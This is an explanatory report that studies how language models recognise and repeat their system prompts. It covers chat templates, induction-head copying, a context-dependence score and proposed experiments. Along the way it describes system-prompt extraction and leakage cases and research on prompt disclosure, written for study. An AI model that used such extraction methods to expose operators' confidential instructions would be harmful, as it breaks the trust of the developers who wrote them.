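# Why language models can identify their own context as a system prompt: copying from context versus learned knowledge of what prompts are

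## What is a system prompt, and what does it mean for a model to identify one?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a language model for a whole conversation, usually as text before the user's first message. They can set the assistant's name, subjects and tone, and the tools it may use. In its programming reference, OpenAI defines a system message as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user sends. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and they may not know that any instructions exist, as OpenAI (2025) points out in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

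Some system prompts take up a few lines. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects system prompts on his blog, quotes one that Derek Willis wrote for sorting political fundraising emails. The model must return only the name of the committee behind each email and the name of the sender. Others are far longer, such as the one that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts at the start of every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies up-to-date information, such as which models the company now offers, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic began publishing these prompts in August 2024. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

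A chatbot asked about its instructions will often repeat them and call them its system prompt. Copying text from earlier in the conversation could explain the repetition. Classifying that text as a system prompt seems to draw on knowledge about chatbots, but whether it does depends on what the model receives and in what form.

### Tokens, context and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's fixed vocabulary. Solar Open, for example, has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). In OpenAI's sample code for its gpt-oss models, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, numbered 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The number 17 appears twice because it represents the digit 2. The model predicts the next token from the list of tokens so far, adds it to the list and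 repeats the process.

Everything a model uses to make a prediction comes from either its context or its weights. The context is all the text the model can read while it writes its next word. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they store everything the model knows independently of its context. A model knows from its weights that bakeries sell bread, but if it answers that a particular bakery closes on Mondays, it most likely got that from the context.

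Training usually begins with a huge body of text, from which a base model learns only to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, largely by training it further on text formatted as conversations. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for language models, every such model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. An assistant differs from its base model in what it has learned to expect after a customer's question.

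Developers provide a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant, or tool (for the output of programs that the model can call). A chat template, the model's fixed format, joins the messages into one stream of text, in which markers called role tags show each message's role.

### One conversation in two forms

Suppose that a developer builds an assistant for a bakery's website. She writes a message with the role "system", in three lines:

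> You are the assistant of Hazel Street Bakery. The shop opens at 7 a.m. and is closed on Mondays. Offer yesterday's bread at half price, but only to customers who ask about discounts.

A customer then types a question, "Can I buy rye bread on Monday?", and the website's software stores it as a second message with the role "user". In the developer's program these are two separate items, and nobody could confuse them. The chat template then turns them into something like this, with the markers described in words:

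> (marker that opens a system message) You are the assistant of Hazel Street Bakery. The shop opens at 7 a.m. and stays shut on Mondays. Offer yesterday's bread at half price, but only to customers who ask about discounts. (marker that closes the message) (marker that opens a user message) Can I buy rye bread on Monday? (marker that closes the message) (marker that opens an assistant message)

The model receives this stream and continues it, perhaps with "Sorry, we stay shut on Mondays." Hugging Face warns that without the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying, so the bakery's assistant might add a second question as if it were the customer. This can happen because the assistant is still a model that predicts text. Some models don't need the marker.

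If the customer writes again, the software resends the whole stream with the first answer and the new question added at the end. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the model does not remember the conversation between turns and reads everything again each time. The bakery's three lines are therefore normally in the text the model reads for every reply, so it can repeat them after ten questions by copying them, without having remembered them.

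The markers vary a good deal between models. Hugging Face shows two chat models that were built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but use different markers, and adds that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a paper on how models treat text under different roles, records the exact opening and closing markers for each model across model families because no common form exists. So a model has to learn its own template's markers in training.

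Templates can also add text that no developer wrote. The template for SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, inserts a default system message with the model's name and maker when the developer supplies none. The template for Llama 3.2 adds a knowledge cutoff and the current date, as Hugging Face shows. A conversation that appears empty may therefore contain a system message, which complicates experiments on what models produce without a system prompt.

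### No separate channel

The system prompt has no channel of its own in this arrangement. Telephone networks once mixed commands and speech in a similar way. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) recalls how AT&T had to redesign its switches to separate the two. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, sent commands between phone and switch on a different channel from voices, so whistling into the handset no longer affected the switch. Some database queries similarly keep a customer's data separate from the programmer's commands, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

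*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model doesn't separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token. *Templates for Chat Models*, an older guide from Hugging Face, says that models operate on linear sequences of tokens and have no built-in special handling for roles. For example, in OpenAI's gpt-oss format, the marker that opens a message is token 200006 and the digit 2 is token 17. Both are in the same vocabulary, and the model processes them in the same way.

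This claim is about how the input is constructed, and a trained model can still treat the system message differently from the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role tags as reserved vocabulary entries that the model learns to parse and that serve a structural rather than linguistic purpose. OpenAI specifies that the application, not the model, sets the role of each message. The developer's lines and the customer's question therefore arrive with different labels. But the labels are part of the text, and the model learned any significance they have for it. How strongly models register them has to be measured.

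### Four abilities

"The model identified its system prompt" can describe several different performances, and the bakery conversation can keep them apart.

One way to identify a system prompt is to reproduce its text, as the assistant does when it writes out the three lines word for word. Real models can do this with some accuracy. In December 2024, Willison gave a single request to WebDev Arena, a site that compares models at building web pages, and two models each produced a page that displayed the same system prompt. The two models are unlikely to have made up the same long text independently, so both probably copied it from their context. A model can reproduce text without understanding what it is, just as a clerk can copy out a page in a language she cannot read. A model that repeats "the lines above" for the bakery's customer may only be copying in this way.

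A model can also recite a long document that it learned in training, even when the document is not in its context. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a text about its values that was absent from the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the text had been part of training. To someone who sees only the output, this kind of recall can look just like the disclosure of a prompt.

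Locating the text means picking out the right stretch of the context. Suppose the customer pastes in three lines from the bakery's old leaflet, with different opening hours. An assistant that can locate its system prompt will still pick out only the developer's lines. How hard this is depends on the request. In January 2025, ChatGPT gave Willison its instructions for scheduling reminders after he referred to them by their position in the conversation rather than by name. That request already specified the location. If the customer mentions only a "system prompt", the model has to use the name to find the text.

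Naming works in the other direction, with the model starting from the text and saying what it is. The bakery's assistant might answer that the line about half-price bread belongs to its system prompt, or that the shop wrote it as an instruction and the customer didn't write it. The template can supply this answer, even though naming looks like the clearest case of knowledge about prompts. In SmolLM2's format, the plain word "system" comes right before the developer's text, so a model could simply match it to the words "system prompt" in a question.

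OpenAI says its format for gpt-oss puts the instructions that most people would call the system prompt in a message with the role "developer", while the "system" message holds the model's identity, some dates and settings such as the reasoning effort. A model that only matched the word "system" would pick the wrong message. The change of name seems to have been mostly a convention. When OpenAI introduced developer messages for its reasoning models, Willison judged the switch purely aesthetic because, as far as he could tell, the old system prompts still worked exactly as before. The role tag does not link the two terms, so a model needs to get that link from somewhere else to call a developer message a system prompt.

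The last ability is deciding whether to disclose the prompt. "Deciding" here means only that the output varies with whether the text is fit to share, and implies nothing about deliberation. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to keep the exact wording of system and developer messages private by default, though they may usually share facts such as their identity and available tools. It compares the assistant to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but does not hand it over. In one example, a developer tells the assistant that it may not grant refunds and that it should use empathetic language when turning customers down. The developer allows it to share the first instruction but not the second, so the correct reply to a question about refunds discloses only the first.

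At the bakery, the assistant would tell a customer who asks about discounts that yesterday's bread is half price, but would decline to recite the rule that it may tell only customers who ask. OpenAI wants its models to behave this way, but says its production models do not yet fully do so.

### One ability without another

An assistant can also name its system prompt without reproducing it, the reverse of the clerk's case. For example, it can say that it has a system prompt from the bakery but refuse to repeat any of it. An observer cannot tell from the refusal whether the assistant could have repeated the prompt accurately.

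A refusal can be even weaker evidence that a model has located a system prompt in its context. OpenAI asks models to neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist. A model that follows this rule might give the same refusal whether its context contains three lines of instructions or none. It may only have learned to refuse questions about its instructions.

A model can follow the instructions in a system prompt without identifying it as one. When the assistant answers that the shop is closed on Mondays, it uses the second line of its system prompt, but it could have used the same sentence from a leaflet in the customer's message. Replies that depend on who wrote the text are better evidence that the model has identified the prompt. In an example from OpenAI, a developer sets up an assistant to check JSON, a data format, and a user writes only "Hi!". A reply that complains of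 finding no JSON counts as a fault, because it treats the developer's instruction as if the user had just given it. An assistant that invites the user to paste some JSON has treated the instruction as the developer's, even if it never mentions a system prompt.

In this report, a model identifies a system prompt when it treats a particular stretch of its context as the system prompt. It can show this by naming the text, locating it, or acting on its status as the system prompt. Reproducing the text, even word for word, does not by itself count as identification.

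Reproducing the text seems to require no knowledge of what prompts are, but naming it seems to require some, unless the role tag supplies the word. Locating and deciding are harder to classify, because a model might do either by copying, by using knowledge of prompts from its training, or by inferring from the role structure of the conversation. The customer could see the same answer in all three cases.

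## What are the competing explanations, and how could a test tell them apart?

Suppose a customer asks the bakery's assistant for its system prompt. The assistant replies that its system prompt has three lines, about its role, the opening hours and half-price bread, and repeats them correctly. At least five explanations fit this answer. Some mostly explain how the assistant can repeat the words, and others why it calls them its system prompt, so more than one can be true. Tests can help tell them apart because they predict different results when someone changes the prompt, the format of the conversation or the model's training.

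### Five explanations

The assistant may be copying. The three lines are in its context and the request points back to earlier text, so a general ability to repeat such text would be enough. Researchers have traced part of this ability to induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. *RepeatLeakage* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strong claim that a model repeating something relies on the context and not on the knowledge in its weights.

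Copying explains how an assistant can disclose private text. If the three lines have never appeared outside the bakery's own software, the assistant cannot have learned them in training. Copying might also produce the label "system prompt", because the customer's question contains those words. The assistant could repeat them, followed by whatever comes first in its context. It would still rely on weights trained to copy, but it would need no stored knowledge of the text or of chatbots.

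A model could learn about chatbots during pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) points out that the training text includes papers, textbooks and code about language models. A model could learn from these that developers write instructions for chatbots, that the instructions usually come first, and that people call them a system prompt. It could then apply those facts to its own conversation, even though nothing in the context states them.

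This would be a case of out-of-context reasoning, which Berglund and colleagues test with fictitious chatbots. They train a model on the statements that a company named Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German, then ask how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The question mentions neither Pangolin nor German, so the model has to combine the two facts. A model could also reply in German because its context told it to or because it had memorized that exact exchange, and the output would look the same.

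But knowing about chatbots may not be enough. Berglund and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Brad Pitt, who has amnesia, reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know that chatbots have system prompts without treating the top of its own context as one. A version of the explanation that assumes less avoids this problem. If chatbots in the training text usually answer questions about their system prompt by quoting their opening instructions, a model that continues the conversation in the usual way will do the same, with no knowledge of itself.

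Developers can also teach the answer directly in post-training, by including conversations in which a user asks about the instructions and the assistant replies well. OpenAI has a reason to do this because it wants its models to keep the exact wording of those instructions private by default. Berglund and colleagues note that training on human feedback rewards models for accurate statements about themselves, but they are unsure how far models acquire new concepts at this stage, which uses a very small share of the training data. A model may not need much of a concept here, since it could learn to answer questions about its instructions by responding in a particular way about the text in a particular place.

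Another explanation is that the model infers the status of the text from its role tags, position and style. In the Llama 3.1 template, which *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces, the role tags contain the plain words "system", "user" and "assistant". The bakery's lines come before everything else, address the assistant as "you" and give it orders. A careful reader who had never heard of system prompts could work out that somebody had set up the assistant before the customer arrived. The model must have learned from training what such clues mean, so this explanation overlaps with the previous two. It differs in implying that if the clues change, the identification should change too, even when the words stay the same.

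Finally, each of these explanations could account for a different part of the behavior. Copying might supply the three lines, while the model uses role tags and position to find them. Pretraining might supply the term "system prompt" and its meaning, and post-training might determine whether the model discloses the text. This combined explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failed prediction on one of the parts. To make it testable, they have to state their predictions in advance, for example that removing the role tags makes the prompt harder to locate but no harder to repeat.

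### Two meanings of "memorisation"

Writers on this subject use "memorisation" in two senses. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "prompt memorization" to mean that a model accurately reproduces a prompt from its context. In the wider literature, the word usually refers to text from training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) uses it when a model can reproduce specific training sequences. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper say a trained model has memorised a text when the text has left such a strong imprint on its weights that someone may be able to extract it. They call the term unfortunate because it suggests a person studying for an exam.

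Some researchers contrast memorised knowledge with context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of the statement that Argentina are the men's football world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model that learned this in training now needs its context to correct it.

A model could identify its context as a system prompt by copying that label from the context or by using what it learned in training about system prompts. Both may produce the same answer, but only a model using learned knowledge could still identify the prompt if the label were removed.

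Confusing the two leads to mistakes about where a text is. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) argues that if someone can extract memorised training text from a model, its parameters must encode that text, because "there is nowhere else it could be." This is a good argument when the text is absent from the context, but a system prompt is normally in the context. Someone who applied the argument to the bakery's system prompt would conclude that its three lines were now in the weights, and that another shop's assistant built on the same model might recite them. Unless somebody has trained the model on those lines, it can't recite them once the system message is deleted.

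The opposite mistake is to take recalled text, such as the one about Claude's values, for a system prompt in the context.

A model's weights can also help it copy text that they don't store. Liang and colleagues propose two hypotheses about why models disclose their prompts. One is that attention, which carries information between tokens, links the prompt's tokens directly to the answer's. The other is that a model more readily discloses prompts with familiar wording, meaning that it can predict each next token fairly well. Even an unpublished prompt can be familiar in this sense if it resembles thousands of others. The rest of this report uses "copying" for text that a model takes from its context and "recall from weights" for text that it learned in training.

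### A score for dependence on context

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can measure how far a disclosed text depends on the context. Call the text *s* and the question *q*. The context-dependence score is

> D(s) = log P(s | s in context, q) − log P(s | s absent, q)

Here P is the probability that the model answers the question with exactly that text. The researcher supplies *s* as the answer, one token at a time, records the probability of each token given everything before it, and adds up the logarithms. She then removes *s* from the context and repeats the calculation. A positive score means that the text is a likelier answer when it is in the context. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and an increase of one nat means the probability is about 2.7 times as high.

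Translation researchers have used a score of this form. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) uses it to find words that become much more likely when a translation system is also given the preceding sentences, and notes that it would work for any conditional language modelling problem. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) takes the same difference for whole sentences and divides it by the number of tokens, so that long and short sentences can be compared.

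The bakery's prompt is roughly 40 tokens long. Suppose, for illustration, that the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is 0.98 with the prompt in the context and 0.05 without it.

> D(s) = 40 × (ln 0.98 − ln 0.05) ≈ 40 × 2.98 ≈ 119 nats

The answer is more than 10⁵¹ times as likely with the text present. A probability of 0.05 per token is plausible even for a private text, because earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict. For example, the next token after "The shop opens at 7" is easy to guess.

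Now suppose the model memorised a published prompt of the same length in training, and gives each token in it a probability of 0.90 even when the prompt is not in the context.

> D(s) = 40 × (ln 0.98 − ln 0.90) ≈ 40 × 0.085 ≈ 3.4 nats

The text is only about 30 times as likely with the prompt in the context as without it, but the model might still have copied it when the prompt was there, rather than recalling it from its weights. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem: when a document is in both the context and the training data, the output cannot show which of the two the model used.

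Stock phrases such as "You are a helpful assistant" also score low, because they are likely openings for a system prompt whether or not they are in the context. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, raise a similar problem for training text. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it memorised that sentence, or because the name is a common placeholder. To separate these cases, they compare the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its probability after other openings drawn from the training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) instead compares models that had the text in their training data with models that did not. This is the counterpart of D(s) for recall from weights, but it requires training many models.

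The score also depends on how the researcher removes the system prompt. If she deletes the system message, the template may insert a default one, and the context becomes shorter. Replacing the prompt with another of similar length is probably fairer. She should also compute the score after an unrelated question. Liu and Chu study contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give text higher probability merely because it is in the context. For example, if the context contains "Paris is part of France", that sentence may become a likelier reply to a question about Tokyo. If the bakery's prompt scored as high after a question about rye bread as after a request for the system prompt, the request would not explain the score. A model that refuses the request will score low even if it could have copied the text well.

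A high score is strong evidence that the words came from the context, but no evidence that the model knows what they are. The bakery's three lines would score the same if the model took them for a poem, so researchers have to measure recognition separately. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this for single words. They delete a word from the context and see whether the model's next prediction changes, then ask the same model whether deleting the word would change it. They call it "phantom context influence" when the prediction changes but the model answers that it wouldn't.

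### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the expected result of each of six changes. Except in the last column, the results assume that only one explanation is at work. An invented prompt is text that a model presents as its system prompt but that isn't in its context.

| Change | Copying | Knowledge from pretraining | Post-training | Role tags, position and style | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
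| Remove the system prompt | The exact text disappears; the model may copy something else | The model recites a prompt it knows or writes an invented prompt | The model gives a trained reply, such as a denial | The model finds no system prompt, or picks other text that resembles one | The exact text disappears, but the model can still say what a system prompt is |
| Alter a published prompt | The altered wording appears | The published wording returns in places | The altered wording appears, unless post-training taught the original | The model still identifies the text; no prediction about wording | The altered wording appears with the right name |
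| Move the same text to a user message | Repetition stays accurate | The model may still call it a system prompt, because it resembles one | The trained replies become less likely | The model stops calling it a system prompt, unless its style misleads | Repetition stays accurate, but the name changes |
| Strip the role tags | Nothing changes | Little changes | The trained replies become less reliable | The model falls back on position and style | Repetition stays accurate; locating and naming get worse |
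| Train only on text that predates chatbots | Repetition still works | The model cannot explain what a system prompt is | Naming works only if post-training teaches it | The model separates the instructions from the question, but lacks the term | Repetition works; naming waits for post-training |
| Ask for a translation | The model fails or gives the original wording | The model can translate the text and name it | The model translates or refuses, as with the original | The model picks the right text; no prediction about translating | The model translates the right text |

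One test is to alter a published prompt so that the context disagrees with what the model learned in training. A developer could change a date in one of the prompts that Anthropic publishes and give it to a model that was probably trained on the original. The model's answer would then contain the new date if it copied from the context, or the original date if it relied on learned knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) applies the same idea to facts, for example by using a context that places Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) counts an answer as recall if it stays correct despite the false context. The test only covers the altered passages, so for a long prompt the developer would need to spread small changes throughout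 the text.

If a model can translate its prompt, that counts against the narrowest form of copying, word-for-word reproduction, as the whole explanation, because the translated words are not in the context. It does little to support knowledge of prompts, since a model could know the languages without knowing anything about prompts. To check that the translation's content came from the context, the researcher could compute a version of D(s) for the translated text with and without the original prompt present.

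Removing the role tags takes away a possible clue, but it also takes the model out of the format it was trained on. If the model then fails to identify its system prompt, it may have lost the clue, or the unfamiliar format may have made it perform worse in general. Testing it on an unrelated task in the same format would help tell these explanations apart. Moving the text to a user message avoids the problem because the format stays intact, but the text must still come first if the researcher wants to change only its role.

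The post-training explanation makes the least specific predictions in the table, because a developer could have trained the model to give almost any reply. To test it properly, an outsider would need to know what the post-training examples contained or compare the assistant with its base model on the same text.

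## How does a model repeat text from its context word for word?

Copying is the explanation researchers can examine most directly, because they can watch a model's internal activity while it repeats a text and see what goes wrong when they switch parts of the model off. Most of these experiments use random tokens, word lists or ordinary prose instead of system prompts. Researchers now understand fairly well from them how a model gets from one word of a text to the next, but know much less about how it gets to the first word.

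### One sentence, word by word

Suppose the bakery's assistant is repeating the line that begins "The shop opens at 7 a.m." and has written "The shop". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, updates its representation of every token in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head "attends" to an earlier token when it gives that token a large weight.

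Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how a pair of heads in different layers can copy text. At the bakery, the pair would work like this:

1. An early head adds to each token some information about the token before it. In the system prompt, "opens" now carries the information that "shop" came just before.
2. The last word of the unfinished reply is also "shop". In a later layer, the induction head looks for a token that followed "shop" earlier in the context, and attends to "opens".
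3. The induction head raises the probability of the token it attends to, so "opens" becomes the likeliest next word.
4. The model writes "opens", which is now the last word of the reply. The same steps produce "at", then "7", then "a.m."

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the early head is necessary because "opens" and the second "shop" have no information in common until that head has run. Ordinary attention heads learn to act as induction heads during standard training, without being designed to.

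Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the text and make that token more likely to come next. Random tokens are a good test because training can't have taught the model which one comes next. The rule works for any tokens, so a model can copy the bakery's private instructions as easily as a famous speech.

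The evidence is strongest for small models. To gauge how well a model uses its context, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models with only attention layers, almost all of this improvement disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They did not run this experiment on their full-scale models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found individual heads that copied repeated sentences, but did not show that these heads accounted for most of the improvement.

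Copying in a large model may involve many more heads than this pair. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads one after another, starting with those that seemed to copy least. The model's total copying capacity fell almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly every head contributes a little.

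### Starting and stopping

An induction head needs an earlier match. A customer who asks for the system prompt does not supply its first word, so the head has nothing to match until the assistant has written some of the prompt. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by supplying the start of the text themselves. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) gave their models two copies of a passage and the first word of a third copy.

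The format of the conversation might help an induction head start copying the system prompt. In their experiments on prompt disclosure, Liang and colleagues put a plain label and a colon before the system prompt, the user's message and the reply. An induction head could match the colon before the reply to the one before the system prompt, and so predict the prompt's first word. But the user's message also follows a colon, so matching the colon alone would not favor either text. Some other part of the model has to use the user's request to choose between them.

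Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied function-vector heads, whose outputs help determine which task a model performs. They took these outputs from a prompt that asked for French-to-English translation and inserted them while the model was translating from German to Russian. The model then gave the right word in English instead of Russian. A similar signal might make a model start copying when it is asked for its system prompt, but this experiment used single words and did not test how a model chooses where to start copying in a long context.

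An induction head does not explain how the model chooses where to start, which is part of locating the text rather than reproducing it. Once the model has written the first few words, copying can produce most of the rest.

The model also has to stop copying. An induction head alone would continue past the line about half-price bread to whatever follows it. If the chat template closes every message with the same marker, copying that marker would end the reply in the right place. This is a guess, and it would not work for formats without such a marker.

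Models sometimes stop copying in the wrong place. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes a model that had to extract a full laboratory procedure from a scientific article but stopped after the first sentence, apparently because the period was a natural place to end.

### When the same words occur twice

The word "at" appears twice in the bakery's prompt, in "opens at 7 a.m." and in "bread at half price". A head that matched only the current word would find both places and might continue with either "7" or "half". Matching the last two words, "opens at", leaves only "7".

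Jelassi and colleagues tested how many tokens a transformer matches when it copies text. They trained a small transformer to copy random strings of letters, then gave it strings in which a short run of letters occurred twice, usually followed by a different letter each time. It copied accurately when the repeated run was up to four letters long, but its accuracy began to fall at five. It seems to have used roughly the last five letters to find its place.

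They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by matching the last *n* tokens, and that it fails no more often than the text contains a repeated run of that length. For random text of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *D*, the chance of such a run is less than

> L² / Dⁿ

In 1,000 tokens of uniformly random text with a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability that any two-token run repeats is at most 1,000,000 / 2,500,000,000, or 0.0004, so matching two tokens would almost always be enough for a model to keep its place. System prompts are far more repetitive and reuse phrases such as "do not" and "the user", so a model needs longer matches.

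Even the strongest models can fail to copy text exactly. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of zeros and ones and on lists of numbers. On the longer inputs, the models often copied fewer than half of the strings without error, even though the inputs were well within their context limits. Wen and colleagues also tested three models on strings they made by repeating a short block until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then changing some tokens at random. All three models copied less accurately when fewer tokens had been changed.

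We would expect this if models find their place by matching nearby text instead of counting positions. Wen and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture, though they support it with theory and an analysis of attention patterns. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) gives a starker example, in which Qwen3.5 had to copy strings of 300 identical characters. One reply ran too long, another stopped too early and a third was empty. Every position in such a string looks like its neighbors, so the nearby text does not indicate how much has been copied. Because few system prompts resemble these strings, the failures are better evidence of how models copy than of how often they make mistakes when disclosing a system prompt.

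### Models with a fixed memory

A transformer can attend to any earlier token in its context. State-space models, such as Mamba, instead compress the preceding text into an internal state of fixed size. This saves memory and computing time on long texts, but it limits how much they can repeat.

Jelassi and colleagues prove the limit by counting. If a model has |S| possible states and reads a random text of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *D*, its probability of making an error when it copies the text satisfies

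> P(error) > 1 − |S| / D^L

There are D^L possible texts. If the model has fewer states than that, some texts must leave it in the same state, and from then on it cannot tell them apart.

For a text as short as the bakery's prompt, this hardly matters. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the prompt's 40 tokens take about 620 bits. Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers, which could hold at least 2,000 such tokens. But a model with enough room may still not learn to use it for copying.

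Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, copied long passages of web text much better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text. When they shuffled the words, both kinds of model copied worse, and the largest Mamba model copied none of the 300-token strings correctly. Ordinary prose is easier to copy because a model can predict part of it and so has less to store.

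The result shows that the ability to reproduce a prompt is separate from learned knowledge of what prompts are. A chatbot built on a pure state-space model could be trained on many descriptions of system prompts, follow its own, and correctly identify it as a system prompt, yet still be unable to repeat a long one accurately. Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrid designs that add some attention to a state-space model, which should reduce this weakness.

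### Copying the words and copying the meaning

A model can also copy the meaning of a passage without its exact words. In four base models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, Feucht and colleagues found separate sets of attention heads for the two kinds of copying, which they call token induction heads (exact words) and concept induction heads (meaning).

To find heads that copy whole words, researchers used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama-2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely. A head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely, one step before the model needs it. The researchers ran the model on a text in which the word had occurred earlier, took the output of one head, and inserted it into a run in which the word had not occurred. If the probability of "ax" rose, the head was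 probably copying the word as a unit. Such heads tend to attend to the end of a word, while heads that copy single tokens attend to the next token.

Feucht and colleagues then switched off each set of heads while the models copied or translated lists of ten words. Without their token heads, the models could no longer copy nonsense, but they could still translate and give synonyms. Switching off the concept heads made them worse at translation and synonyms, but they copied nonsense as well as before. The models could still copy ordinary English words with either set switched off, because they could use the other set to do it. The separation was less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9B.

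With 32 of its token heads switched off, Llama-2-7B was asked to repeat a sentence from a novel. It kept the meaning but rearranged the phrases and dropped a few words. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way and asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a single line of code that did the same thing.

Concept heads help explain how a model could translate its system prompt. When Feucht and colleagues took the output of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" and put it into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7B wrote "child" in Chinese. Their output carried a meaning that the model could express in another language. Olsson and colleagues had earlier found a head that both helped translate between English, French and German and copied random tokens.

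An assistant that gives the bakery's prompt in French may therefore be copying the meaning of the text in its context. A model might paraphrase because its post-training led it to avoid exact disclosure, or because the concept heads happened to have more influence than the token heads.

### Models that alter what they repeat

Exact copying is also hard because the small chance of an error at each token adds up. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the effect as exponential. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, it has about a 96% chance of reproducing a 40-token prompt without a mistake, but only about a 14% chance for a 2,000-token prompt.

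*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) summarizes a study in which models had to reproduce a given passage from a contract, a scientific text, program code or a random sequence. In one kind of error, called drift, a model replaces the right token with a plausible one and continues, which can look like a correction. In the other, it keeps writing past the end of the passage. The best frontier model in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced the contract passages exactly in only 56.03% of cases, and GPT-4.1-nano did so in 33.33%.

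A copy can drift from the original by a single character. In an example from *When Copying Is Hard*, a model copies a long random key correctly except for one character partway through, where it writes "Ipv" instead of "IPv". The correct token scored only slightly lower than the wrong one.

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* suggests that post-training a model to be helpful and concise may also lead it to summarize or reorganize a long text instead of reproducing it. A chatbot that summarizes its instructions could be doing so because of this training, not to keep them secret.

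These errors complicate the test with an altered published prompt. If the model changes an altered preposition back to the original, it may have substituted a likelier word rather than recalled the published text. The researcher could make similar changes to an unpublished prompt and see how often the model undoes them. A higher rate for the published prompt would be better evidence of recall than the restored words alone.

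### Attention during a disclosure

Liang and colleagues looked at attention in models that were actually disclosing their prompts. Their 2024 work uses older models, but it is one of the few attempts to connect disclosure with individual heads. They designed several scores for how strongly a head links a prompt to the text that the model writes. A simple one is

> α = [Attn(p₁, g₁) × Attn(p₂, g₂) × … × Attn(p_N, g_N)]^(1/N)

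Here p₁ is the first token of the prompt, g₁ is the first token of the model's version of it, and so on up to the last token, N. Attn is the attention weight that a single head gives to the link between two tokens in the same position. The score is the geometric mean of these N weights.

The geometric mean is high only if the head links the texts almost everywhere. For example, if a head gives four pairs of tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.38 but the geometric mean is about 0.11. A second version of the score adjusts for the head's overall attention to the prompt. Two other versions pair each written token with the token before its counterpart in the prompt.

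When a model had disclosed its prompt exactly, Liang and colleagues found eight to ten attention heads with unusually high scores. On a map of attention weights, some of these heads produced a diagonal line, linking each token the model wrote to the same token in the prompt. The same heads stood out for different prompts, and none were in the first three layers. Liang and colleagues infer that the ability to copy the prompt probably comes from pretraining and that certain requests activate it.

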